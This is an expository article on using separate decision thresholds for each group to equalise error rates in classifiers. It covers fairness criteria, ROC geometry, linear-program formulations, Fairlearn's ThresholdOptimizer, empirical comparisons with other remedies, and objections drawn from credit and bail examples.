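# Separate decision thresholds for each group as a fairness remedy, and their limits when group membership is unknown or intersectional

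## Scores, thresholds and error rates by group

Group-specific thresholds are a way to even out the errors in automated decisions across groups of people. A trained model gives each person a score that is higher when some outcome looks more likely, such as repaying a loan or returning to hospital within a month. The decision depends on whether the score reaches a threshold (or cut-off). If a single threshold produces more errors for one group than for another, the organisation can set a separate threshold for each group without changing the model. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the standard form of the method. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but the method assumes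 that the organisation knows each person's group, and it may know this for only some people or for none.

### From a score to a decision

R is a person's score, t is the threshold, and Y is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if not. The decision Ŷ is 1 if R ≥ t, meaning the rule flags, accepts or treats the person, and 0 otherwise.

The best choice of t depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the score is the true probability of the outcome and both kinds are equally bad, flagging everyone above one half produces the fewest errors, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in the textbook chapter *Classification*. Usually, though, one kind is worse. In their lending example, a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns. A loan to someone who will repay with probability p then has a positive expected profit only if p − 6(1 − p) > 0, which puts the threshold at 6/7, or about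 86%.

A false positive is a person whom the rule flags but who does not have the outcome. A false negative is a person who has the outcome but whom the rule does not flag. The two rates that matter most here are the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), which is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule flags, and the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), which is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. The base rate, P(Y = 1), is the share of a group that has the outcome.

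Suppose a hospital scores patients from 0 to 100 for the risk of readmission and flags everyone at 60 or above. These figures are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readmitted (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Readmitted and flagged (true positive rate) | 150 (75%) | 55 (55%) |
| Not readmitted but flagged (false positive rate) | 160 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
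| All flagged | 310 (31%) | 145 (14.5%) |

If a flag brings a follow-up call from a nurse, then 45% of the group B patients who needed the call go without it, against 25% in group A. If the flag brought something unwelcome, group A would be worse off because its false positive rate is higher. A "positive" outcome can be either welcome or unwelcome. Hardt and his co-authors use the word for the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan, while many credit models use it for default. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal "a frequent source of terminological confusion".

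Deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs does not usually close such gaps, because other features carry much of the same information. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, trained models on US records of outpatients taking medication for opioid addiction. Leaving out the sensitive attributes barely changed overall performance, and the differences between groups remained.

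### The ROC curve

When the threshold is so high that the rule flags nobody, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both zero. As the threshold falls, both rates rise, until the rule flags everyone and both equal one. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and plotting the true positive rate (vertical) against the false positive rate (horizontal) gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve for a score no better than guessing runs along the diagonal. The curve for a useful score bows towards the upper left corner, where the rule would flag everyone with the outcome and nobody else. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

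To assess fairness, analysts draw a separate curve for each group. In the invented hospital, a threshold of 60 puts group A at the point (0.20, 0.75) and group B at (0.10, 0.55). If both points lie on one shared curve, the score ranks patients equally well in both groups, and a lower threshold for group B would move it to group A's point. Group B's curve may instead run below group A's, which means the model predicts less accurately for group B, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

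Real curves tend to show some of each. Barocas and his co-authors plot them from aggregate credit score data published by the US Federal Reserve, covering 174,047 people for whom it had both a score and a repayment record. The curves for the four racial and ethnic groups have roughly similar shapes, but the white group's curve encloses a noticeably larger area than the Black group's. Even where two groups' curves coincide, the same point can correspond to a different threshold for each group.

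### Four criteria

Let A stand for group membership, and let a and b be any two groups. Equal opportunity is the criterion that true positive rates are the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The hospital fails it, at 75% against 55%. Equalised odds asks for more, namely that true positive rates and false positive rates are both the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

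Demographic parity ignores the outcome and requires the rule to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. Second, a perfect model fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups. For example, a perfect readmission score would flag 200 patients in group A and 100 in group B, which violates parity. A perfect model always satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds.

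Calibration concerns the score itself, before any threshold. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the members of each group who receive a risk of 30%, about 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

Ordinary training often produces scores that are calibrated within each group. In *Classification*, a standard model that predicts income from census data for California, Texas and Florida is close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups, although it was trained without a fairness constraint. But when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that a single threshold typically violates both demographic parity and the error-rate criteria, unless the score already satisfied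 the criterion in question. This failure motivates the use of more than one threshold.

### Changing the data, the training or the output

Researchers usually classify fairness methods by the stage at which they are applied. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving more weight to records from a group that has few. In-processing changes the training itself, penalizing the model for unequal treatment as well as for inaccuracy. Post-processing adjusts the finished model's outputs or thresholds. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, classify group-specific thresholds as post-processing and say the main attraction of post-processing is that it can treat the model as a black box.

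Post-processing, which changes a model's outputs, has been studied less than changing the training or the data. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications and found that 212 changed the training, 123 the data and 56 the outputs, with some doing more than one. The pattern is similar in medicine. Of the 267 papers in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025) that tried to reduce bias, 31 used post-processing.

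Those counts reflect what researchers like to work on, and researchers mostly have the training data and the code. An organisation that bought its model may have neither the training data nor the means to retrain, but it controls the cut-off, so post-processing is often its only option. Wang and colleagues recommend threshold adjustment when a model comes from a vendor, or when a hospital has already validated it and cannot easily retrain it. They add that clinics already use thresholds to decide whom to call or follow up.

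Hospitals have shown that adjusting thresholds is practical. To fit ready-made COVID-19 screening models to new hospitals, *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (2022) reset the threshold on each site's own patients, aiming for a true positive rate of 0.85. This needed no access to the original training data, the model's architecture or its weights. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues adjusted thresholds for fairness in the record system of New York City's public hospitals, by race and ethnicity for an asthma model and by type of insurance for a readmission model. The adjusted thresholds met all the study's criteria for success, bringing the gaps between groups below 5 percentage points while losing less than 10% in accuracy and changing the number of alerts by less than 20%.

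How well separate thresholds compare with other fairness remedies depends partly on the underlying model. In the opioid study, Wang and her co-authors divided the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means equality. For predictions of early dropout, compared across races, a model built from decision trees started at 0.71. Reweighting the data raised the ratio to 0.98, constrained training to 0.97 and separate thresholds to 0.99. With a neural network, which started at 0.67, reweighting reached 0.95 and thresholds only 0.83, probably because the network's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so moving a threshold changes the decision for few people. The thresholds also often closed a gap by making every group's error rates worse, so a ratio near 1 doesn't necessarily mean that any group is better off.

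### The two moments at which membership matters

Separate thresholds require the protected attribute at two stages. The first is choosing the thresholds, using a tuning sample of past records with known outcomes. Calculating a true positive rate for each group requires every record's score, outcome and group. The second stage is applying the thresholds to a new patient or applicant, whose outcome is not yet known. The rule then needs only the person's score and their group, which determines the threshold. Hardt and his co-authors include this division in their definition of the method, and neither stage uses any other feature of the person.

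The threshold tool in Fairlearn, an open-source software library, also requires group labels, both when it fits the thresholds and whenever it makes a prediction. In the user guide's example, which predicts hospital readmission and compares women with men, the fitted rule has cut-offs of 0.110 and 0.096 for women and 0.104 and 0.099 for men. (Each group has two because the software picks between them at random to hit its target exactly.) Neither pair applies to a patient whose gender field is blank. The guide drops three records of unknown gender before fitting the thresholds, and comments that in real use these would be a red flag about data collection. For race, it keeps "Unknown" as a group with its own thresholds.

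The two needs are quite different in practice. For setting thresholds, a one-off file will do, and even totals are enough. The Federal Reserve obtained race for its credit-score file from the Social Security Administration, and Barocas and his co-authors could work out thresholds for each group from the published aggregates. A lender who wanted to apply those thresholds would need to know the race of every applicant, one at a time, for as long as the rule was in use. Four situations are possible:

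| Group known in the tuning sample? | Group known for the new person? | Where this leaves the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It can set a threshold for each group and apply it |
| Yes | No | It can measure the gap and work out thresholds, but cannot tell which one applies to the next person |
| No | Yes | It can place new people in groups, but has no evidence on where each group's threshold should lie |
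| No | No | It can neither measure the gap nor apply a threshold by group |

A lender that has the Federal Reserve's file but doesn't ask about race on its application form knows group membership only for people in the tuning sample. A hospital that starts asking for ethnicity this year has the opposite problem. It knows the group of every new patient, but the outcomes on file are for earlier patients, who were not asked. It will slowly build up outcomes for patients whose group it knows. An organisation that never asks will not, so it must either infer membership from other data, such as name and address, or find a rule that doesn't need it. Real files can also fit no single row of the table, because the attribute is recorded for some people and blank for others.

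### What the remedy needs

For separate thresholds to work as designed, five conditions have to hold.

1. The organisation may use membership. The rule applies a different standard to people because of their group, and Fairlearn's guide cautions that one might argue this is disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law.
2. Past records include membership, alongside the score and the outcome.
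3. The organisation knows the membership of each new person at the moment of decision.
4. The groups are few. Two groups need two thresholds, but combinations of attributes, such as Black women over 60, need many more.
5. Each group supplies enough cases. Hardt and his co-authors set sampling error aside and treat the true rates as known, whereas a real tuning sample yields only estimates. For the true positive rate, moreover, only people who have the outcome count: in the invented hospital, group B has 1,000 patients on file, and its rate rests on 100 of them.

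## How separate thresholds equalise error rates

When all five conditions hold, choosing the thresholds is a small optimisation problem. The organisation decides how bad each kind of mistake is, picks a criterion such as equal opportunity, and looks for the thresholds that meet it with the lowest weighted total of mistakes. An example with two groups and three cut-offs is enough to show most of the possible outcomes.

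### A worked example

Groups A and B each contain 100 people with a disease and 400 without it. These invented figures give the number of people whom a test score flags at each cut-off:

| Cut-off | A: sick flagged | A: healthy flagged | B: sick flagged | B: healthy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| 50 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a missed case is three times as harmful as a false alarm. A single cut-off of 60 for both groups gives a true positive rate of 80% in A and 60% in B. It misses 60 sick people and raises 88 false alarms, so the total harm is 3 × 60 + 88 = 268.

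Lowering B's cut-off to 50 while keeping A's at 60 gives both groups a true positive rate of 80%, which satisfies equal opportunity. The cost falls slightly, to 260. However, the gap between the false positive rates widens, because B's rises from 12% to 25% while A's stays at 10%.

Equalised odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. When B's true positive rate is 80%, its false positive rate is 25%. No cut-off gives A both of these rates, because the score is more accurate for A. A cut-off of 60 gives A a true positive rate of 80% but a false positive rate of only 10%. The only way to match B's rates is to make A's decisions worse. The rule can apply the cut-off of 60 with probability 0.79, and otherwise ignore the score and flag people at random with probability 0.8. A's true positive rate stays at 80%, and its false positive rate rises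 to 0.79 × 10% + 0.21 × 80%, or about 25%.

| Rule | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off of 60 | 80%, 60% | 10%, 12% | 60 | 88 | 268 |
| Equal opportunity: A at 60, B at 50 | 80%, 80% | 10%, 25% | 40 | 140 | 260 |
| Equalised odds: A partly at random, B at 50 | 80%, 80% | 25%, 25% | 40 | 200 | 320 |

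The random step changes about 70 of the 500 decisions in group A. About 62 healthy people gain a flag and about two lose one. Three or four sick people lose their flag, and the same number whom the cut-off had missed gain one. Nobody in group B is better off than under equal opportunity.

The equal opportunity rule has a lower total cost than the common cut-off because the same score means a different risk in each group. Among people who score between 50 and 60, 10 out of 50 are sick in A (20%) and 20 out of 72 in B (28%). With these costs, flagging someone lowers the expected cost when their risk is above 25%, so 50 is the right cut-off for B. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that if a score is calibrated within each group, the same cut-off minimises the cost for every group. That cut-off is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined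 cost of a false positive and a false negative (here 1/(1 + 3), or 25%), and moving a group's threshold away from it can only add to the total cost.

### Rules that use only the score and the group

Hardt and colleagues restrict the search to what they call derived predictors, whose decisions depend only on the score (or the model's original yes-or-no decision) and the person's group, possibly with an element of chance. Two people with the same score and group therefore have the same chance of being flagged, whatever else distinguishes them.

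The simplest case is a model that supplies only a yes-or-no decision. A derived predictor then needs two numbers for each group: p₁, the chance of flagging someone whom the model flagged, and p₀, the chance of flagging someone whom it did not. If the model's rates in the group are TPR and FPR, the new rates are:

new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

Setting each of the two numbers to 0 or 1 gives four rules: flag nobody, keep every decision, reverse every decision, or flag everyone. On the ROC plot, these rules are the corners of a polygon that contains exactly the pairs of rates achievable for the group. For group A at a cut-off of 60, the corners are (0%, 0%), (10%, 80%), (90%, 20%) and (100%, 100%), with the false positive rate first.

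Equalised odds requires both groups to sit at the same point, so the point must lie where their polygons overlap. Finding the cheapest such point is a linear program, meaning a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear. For two groups there are four unknowns:

minimise the expected cost of missed cases and false alarms

subject to new TPR(A) = new TPR(B), new FPR(A) = new FPR(B), and every p₁ and p₀ between 0 and 1

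Equal opportunity uses the same program without the second equation. The coefficients come from counting how many cases in the tuning sample have each combination of score (or decision), group and outcome. Standard software solves a program of this size almost instantly.

If the hospital in the example had only the yes-or-no decisions made at a threshold of 60, the best equalised odds rule would give both groups a false positive rate of 12% and a true positive rate of 60%. A's true positive rate would fall from 80%, B's rates would not change, and the total cost would be 336. With the scores, the hospital can reduce the cost to 320 by moving B to a better point on its curve, so it is worth asking a vendor for scores as well as decisions.

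### Why equalised odds may need chance

When a classifier outputs a score, each cut-off gives a point on a group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires only that every group have the same true positive rate, which is the height of that point. A continuous curve that climbs from 0% to 100% crosses every height, so each group has a fixed cut-off that gives the chosen rate, and nobody's decision depends on chance. Hardt and colleagues show that the expected loss is a convex function of this rate, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. A simple search can find the best rate by comparing the loss at two rates, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating.

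Equalised odds requires groups to have the same false positive rate as well as the same true positive rate, so separate fixed cut-offs can achieve it only where the groups' ROC curves meet. If the curves are identical, separate fixed cut-offs can achieve equalised odds exactly at any point along them. More often, one curve lies below the other, or the curves cross at a point that would be a poor choice for every group.

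Choosing between two cut-offs at random can give a group error rates that no single cut-off gives. If a rule uses one cut-off for a random half of a group and another for the rest, the group's rates land halfway between the two cut-offs' points on its ROC curve. Other proportions give the other points on the line between them. A group can therefore reach any point between its curve and the diagonal, but none above its curve. The points that all groups can reach lie on or below every group's curve, and the best of them is on the upper edge of that shared region. At each false positive rate, the group with the lowest curve limits the true positive rate that all groups can share.

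There is usually more than one way to use chance to reach a given point. Hardt and colleagues describe a version with two cut-offs per group, which flags everyone above the higher one, nobody below the lower one, and people in between with a set probability. In the worked example, A's higher cut-off could be 70 and its lower one somewhere below 50, with people in between having a 50% to 67% chance of being flagged. This would always flag the 60 sick people who score 70 or more, whereas the rule that sometimes ignores the score could miss any of them.

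Another option is to give up exact equality. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, keep one fixed threshold for each group and choose the thresholds to minimise

(overall error)² + λ × (sum of the squared gaps between groups)

where λ sets how much the gaps matter. The gaps can be in true positive rates, false positive rates, or several measures at once. To make the search fast, the method first fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores for each combination of group and outcome. The authors consider this more reliable than random flipping, since every change follows from how confident the model was. For the worked example, it could settle on cut-offs of 60 and 50 and leave the gap of 15 points in false positive rates.

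### Why the best score is enough

Using only the score and the group looks wasteful. A hospital also knows each patient's age, history and test results, and a rule that used them directly might meet the criterion at a lower cost. Hardt and colleagues prove that no such rule can do better if the score is the best possible one, meaning the true probability of the outcome given all the features and the group:

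r*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a]

The proof takes any rule that satisfies the criterion, however complicated, and builds a substitute that uses only a patient's score and group. For each patient, the substitute draws at random the features of a patient with the same score and group, and applies the original rule to those features. Because the score is the true probability of the outcome, patients who share a score and a group have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their other features. The substitution therefore leaves the relation between decisions and outcomes unchanged in each group, so the substitute has the same error rates and expected loss as the original. Since the substitute is a derived predictor, meaning it uses only the score and the group, some derived predictor is always as good as the best rule that satisfies the criterion.

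The argument applies to equal opportunity, equalised odds and any other criterion that depends only on outcomes, groups and decisions. It assumes that the score may itself use group membership as a feature.

Real scores are imperfect, so a second theorem bounds the damage for equal opportunity and equalised odds. It compares the actual score with the best possible one. For each group, each outcome and each cut-off, one can ask how much the share of people above the cut-off differs between the two scores. If d is the largest such difference, then some rule that derives from the actual score satisfies

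expected loss ≤ lowest possible expected loss under the criterion + 2√2 × d

If no share differs by more than one percentage point and the loss from a single mistake is at most 1, the extra loss is at most about 0.028 per person.

This guarantee is relative to other fair rules, and even the best fair rule may be a poor one. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend getting better features and more data first, and adjusting the thresholds only when that is no longer an option. An organisation also can't compute d, because it doesn't know the best possible score. Experiments are needed to find out whether real scores are close enough.

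### The cost in credit scoring

Hardt and colleagues calculated how much each criterion would cost lenders, using US credit scores. Their data are 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. A borrower defaulted if any of their accounts went unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. Not defaulting is the positive outcome.

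Lenders commonly use a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans. At that score 18% of people default on some account, although the risk on any individual new loan is only about 2%. The study imagines a lender that breaks even at exactly this point, which makes a loan to a defaulter 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid. It then finds the most profitable thresholds under five different policies:

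| Policy | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group, with chance in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group | 69.8% |

Under the first two policies, Black borrowers who would repay find it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian borrowers who would repay. Demographic parity reverses that gap and reduces profit by 30.2%, while equal opportunity closes it and reduces profit by 7.2%.

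Equalised odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. The score predicts default most accurately for white borrowers, and equal opportunity lets the lender benefit from that extra accuracy. Under equalised odds the lender must treat every group as if the score were as weak as it is for the group it predicts worst. It therefore lends more cautiously, and people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan. In the worked example, too, most of the extra cost comes from not using the score's full accuracy in group A.

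As a side effect, equal opportunity also makes loans easier to get for minority borrowers who will default. Hardt and colleagues defend this because of the incentives it creates. With a single cut-off, a small group that the score predicts badly is harmed by the errors and can do nothing about them. With separate thresholds, the lender loses money from the errors instead, and it can reduce them by collecting better data.

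The percentages are calculated from aggregate curves, and no lender tested the policies. The percentages also depend on the break-even point and on using default on any account as the outcome, which was chosen partly because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly. Their order is therefore more informative than their exact values.

### What current software does

The ThresholdOptimizer tool in the Fairlearn library implements this method. The user picks a fairness criterion and an objective, such as accuracy or balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate). According to Fairlearn's reference page, the tool divides the range from 0 to 1 into a grid, of size 1,000 by default, of possible values for the rate being equalised. For each value, it finds the best objective score achievable in each group at that rate and combines the scores,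 weighted by group size. It then keeps the value with the best combined score. For equalised odds, the grid runs over the false positive rate.

In practice, even equal opportunity usually involves some randomness. A tuning sample has a limited number of scores, so the true positive rate changes in small jumps and two groups rarely have exactly the same value. Fairlearn closes the remaining gap by randomly applying one of two nearby cut-offs. In its user guide's readmission example, it flags 37% of the women whose scores fall between the women's two cut-offs and 0.2% of the men whose scores fall between the men's.

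Equalised odds requires far more randomness. When the guide applies it to the same hospital data by race, the fitted rule ignores the score 44.5% of the time for Asian patients, 31.1% for Hispanic patients, 10.7% for African American patients and 7.1% for white patients. When it ignores the score, it flags the patient with a probability of 51.1%. The Asian group has the highest ROC curve, so the rule has to degrade decisions for that group the most. Fairlearn warns that randomly flagging patients regardless of their features is unacceptable in some applications.

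Randomness also makes results harder to reproduce. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that the tool gave different outputs in otherwise identical runs, even with fixed random seeds for the underlying models. The tool draws its own random numbers when it makes a prediction, and its outputs became stable only once Narla also set the seed for those numbers. A hospital that left this seed unset could get different answers for the same patient.

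Since version 0.13.0 the tool has accepted a tolerance, so a user can allow true positive rates to differ by up to, for example, 5 percentage points. The tolerance is not available for equalised odds, where it would help most.

### Hitting target rates with few random changes

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) first choose a target pair of error rates for each group. They then build a rule that meets these targets with as few random changes to individual decisions as possible.

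Working with rates first makes it easier to impose several criteria together, including predictive parity, which requires the same share of flagged people to have the outcome in every group. This share is a ratio of rates, so it does not fit directly into a linear program. The method therefore fixes a common value for the share, solves the resulting linear program, and repeats this for a grid of values.

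In the second step, one version of the method starts from a threshold rule and replaces its decision by a random one with probability λ. If FPR* and FNR* are a group's target false positive and false negative rates, and FPR₀ and FNR₀ are the rates of the threshold rule, then

λ = [(FPR* + FNR*) − (FPR₀ + FNR₀)] / [1 − (FPR₀ + FNR₀)]

For group A in the worked example, starting from the cut-off of 60, this is (0.45 − 0.30)/0.70, or 0.21, as before. Other starting cut-offs can also be used. Starting from 50 also gives 0.21, but the random decision then needs to be a flag only 43% of the time, and the expected number of random changes drops from about 70 to about 51.

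Jiang and Dobriban tested this method on COMPAS, a US dataset of criminal risk scores, with two groups, and on a census task of predicting income, with five. They asked for gaps of at most 5 points in the share flagged, the true positive rate, the false positive rate and predictive parity. Averaged over 50 runs, the method met all four limits to within sampling variation. It randomly changed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the income task. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on the income task. As an upper limit, they also fitted a rule on the test outcomes, which reached 62% and 69%, so almost all of the loss came from the criteria rather than the method.

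Imposing four criteria at once caused the large loss of accuracy. A rival method that targeted only equalised odds lost about one point of accuracy on each dataset, although it left gaps of 4 to 9 points between groups in the error rates. Adding criteria can also widen other gaps. On the income task, the gap between groups in the share of unflagged people who turn out to have the outcome grew from 8 to 23 points.

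The small percentages of changed decisions include only departures from the threshold rule at the start of the second step. They leave out everyone whose decision changed because a threshold moved. In the worked example, starting from a threshold of 50 means fewer random changes, but about 89 people in group A get a different decision from the one they had at 60, compared with 70 under the original scheme. An organisation that wants to change as few existing decisions as possible would have to count changes from its current rule.

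### Thresholds against other methods

Cruz and Hardt used 11,000 models to test whether separate thresholds are second best, as many researchers had assumed because the remedy is so simple. Hundreds of papers had proposed methods that change the data or the training instead. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put thresholds at a disadvantage in two ways. Hardt also helped develop the original method.

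Methods that change the training usually leave some gap between groups, whereas researchers had typically used thresholds to remove the gap. A rule that tolerates a gap of 5 points will look more accurate than one that tolerates none. To compare methods at the same tolerance, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program for relaxed equalised odds, in which the true positive rates of any two groups may differ by at most r, and so may their false positive rates. The program solves for one point for each group, within the region that the group can reach. In the worked example, a tolerance of 5 points reduces the cost from 320 to 285. A tolerance of 15 points reduces it to 260, and A no longer needs random decisions.

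The other problem was that different methods started from different models. If one team builds its fairness method on a strong model and compares it with thresholds on a weak one, the strong model may account for the whole difference. A procedure called unprocessing addresses this. It takes a model trained to be fair, drops the fairness requirement, and gives each group whichever threshold makes the decisions most accurate. This shows how good the underlying scores are. Researchers can then apply fair thresholds to those same scores and see whether the special training achieved anything more.

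The experiment covered four standard kinds of model: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Combining these with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training, gave 20 variants, including the four plain models. Five datasets came from the US census, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and the tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The experiment used each of these twice, once with four racial groups and once with the two largest. A sixth dataset, from a medical expenditure survey, had 49,075 records and three groups. This made 11 scenarios, each with 50 versions of every variant with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models per scenario.

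In each scenario they chose the model with the most accurate scores on validation data, regardless of fairness, and set thresholds on it for every permitted gap in error rates, from zero upwards in steps of one point. On separate test data, the result matched or beat all 1,000 models at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. Before this adjustment, the most accurate model on the income task had a gap of 38 points in one of the error rates with four groups, compared with 16 points with two.

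Thresholds also took much less computation. Once the scores were available, solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, while two of the three methods that change the training took ten to a hundred times as long to fit as the plain model. The methods that change the data were quick, but they lost a lot of accuracy for the fairness they gained.

This is the best evidence in favour of separate thresholds, and it fits the theory. If modern models produce nearly the best possible scores on data of this kind, adjusting those scores should be nearly the best possible remedy. The other fairness methods can still help. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from a model to which one of those methods had been applied. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method had helped by producing better scores, to which thresholds could then be applied.

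The evidence that thresholds perform best is also limited in scope. All the data were tables of personal characteristics, with no images or text. The confidence intervals were wide on the medical survey, and the researchers suggest that scores from smaller datasets may be further from the best possible. They acknowledge that Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in 2017 where thresholds do worse than other methods, but the researchers found no such cases among their own models. The procedure that performed best starts from the best model available, and an organisation that has bought a single model can't make that choice. Thresholds may work less well for such an organisation, as they did for the neural network in the opioid study by Wang and her co-authors. The thresholds also used the recorded race of every person in the test data.

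Later work has not settled the matter. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the older view that changing the training typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, arguing that such methods pursue both aims at once. That is a reason to expect an advantage, but Cruz and Hardt looked for one and didn't find it. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) describes a broader experiment, with seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, but it applies thresholds only to logistic regression. Comparing thresholds with a method that trains another kind of model therefore brings back the problem that unprocessing was meant to solve.

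The most direct later test of the software is less favourable. Across eight evaluations, Narla found that ThresholdOptimizer reduced the gap between groups in the share of people flagged in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been large, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been close to zero. This does not contradict Cruz and Hardt, because Narla did not compare thresholds with other remedies. Some of Narla's datasets were also far smaller than the census files, with as few as 395 records. Narla set the thresholds on the same records that had trained the model, whereas Cruz and Hardt set them on separate records.

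## Objections that hold even when membership is known

Separate thresholds can work as intended and still be the wrong choice. Even when an organisation knows everyone's group, there are objections that separate thresholds may treat people unequally, be unsuitable for decisions that depend on a fixed level of risk, achieve parity by making people worse off, or break the law.

### Equal risk, different decisions

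If a score measures risk correctly, separate thresholds mean that two people with the same risk can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, develop this argument for bail. In their model, a judge decides whether to detain a defendant before trial. Detention has a benefit of 1 if the defendant would otherwise have committed a violent crime, and it costs c in every case. If r is the risk of such a crime given everything the judge can see, detention has an expected net benefit of r − c. The average net benefit of a whole rule is

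u = E[d × (r − c)]

where d is 1 if the judge detains the defendant and 0 otherwise. The judge maximises u by detaining everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race.

Requiring demographic parity or equal false positive rates generally makes the best rule one with a separate threshold for each group. To prove this for false positive rates, suppose that, within some group, a rule detains low-risk defendants while releasing higher-risk ones. If the judge swaps them, the false positive rate falls, because fewer of the people detained would have stayed out of trouble. The judge can then detain more people before the rate returns to its old level, preventing more crime. So any rule that is not a threshold rule can be improved without changing its false positive rate.

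In one illustration, a judge detains white defendants at a risk of 10% or more and Black defendants at a risk of 20% or more. A white defendant with a risk of 15% then waits for trial in jail, while a Black defendant with the same risk waits at home.

Corbett-Davies and his co-authors estimated the harm from such rules using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained a model that did not use race to predict violent reoffending within two years, then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Here, a "low-risk" detainee is someone whom the best single-threshold rule would have released.

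| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold has a drawback too. Under it, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%. The crime figures are also estimates from arrest records, which imperfectly measure who committed a crime.

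A better score would not necessarily end this conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects a group's error rates to its base rate, p, and to its positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data on COMPAS, the criminal risk score, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and true positive rate were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. This explains how COMPAS's critics could find unequal error rates while its developer found equal predictive values in the same data.

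Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score in every group for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in every group for people who do not. Call these averages y and x. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

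p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

The right-hand side is the same for every group, so the base rates must be the same too, unless the score is perfect. In that case x is 0, y is 1 and the last fraction is undefined. Nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Groups with equal base rates can still have different error rates. Groups A and B in the earlier worked example both have a base rate of 20%, yet a common cut-off gives them different true positive rates. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors show the same thing with two simulated populations with equal average risk. One population has more people at very high risk, so a single threshold detains more of its members.

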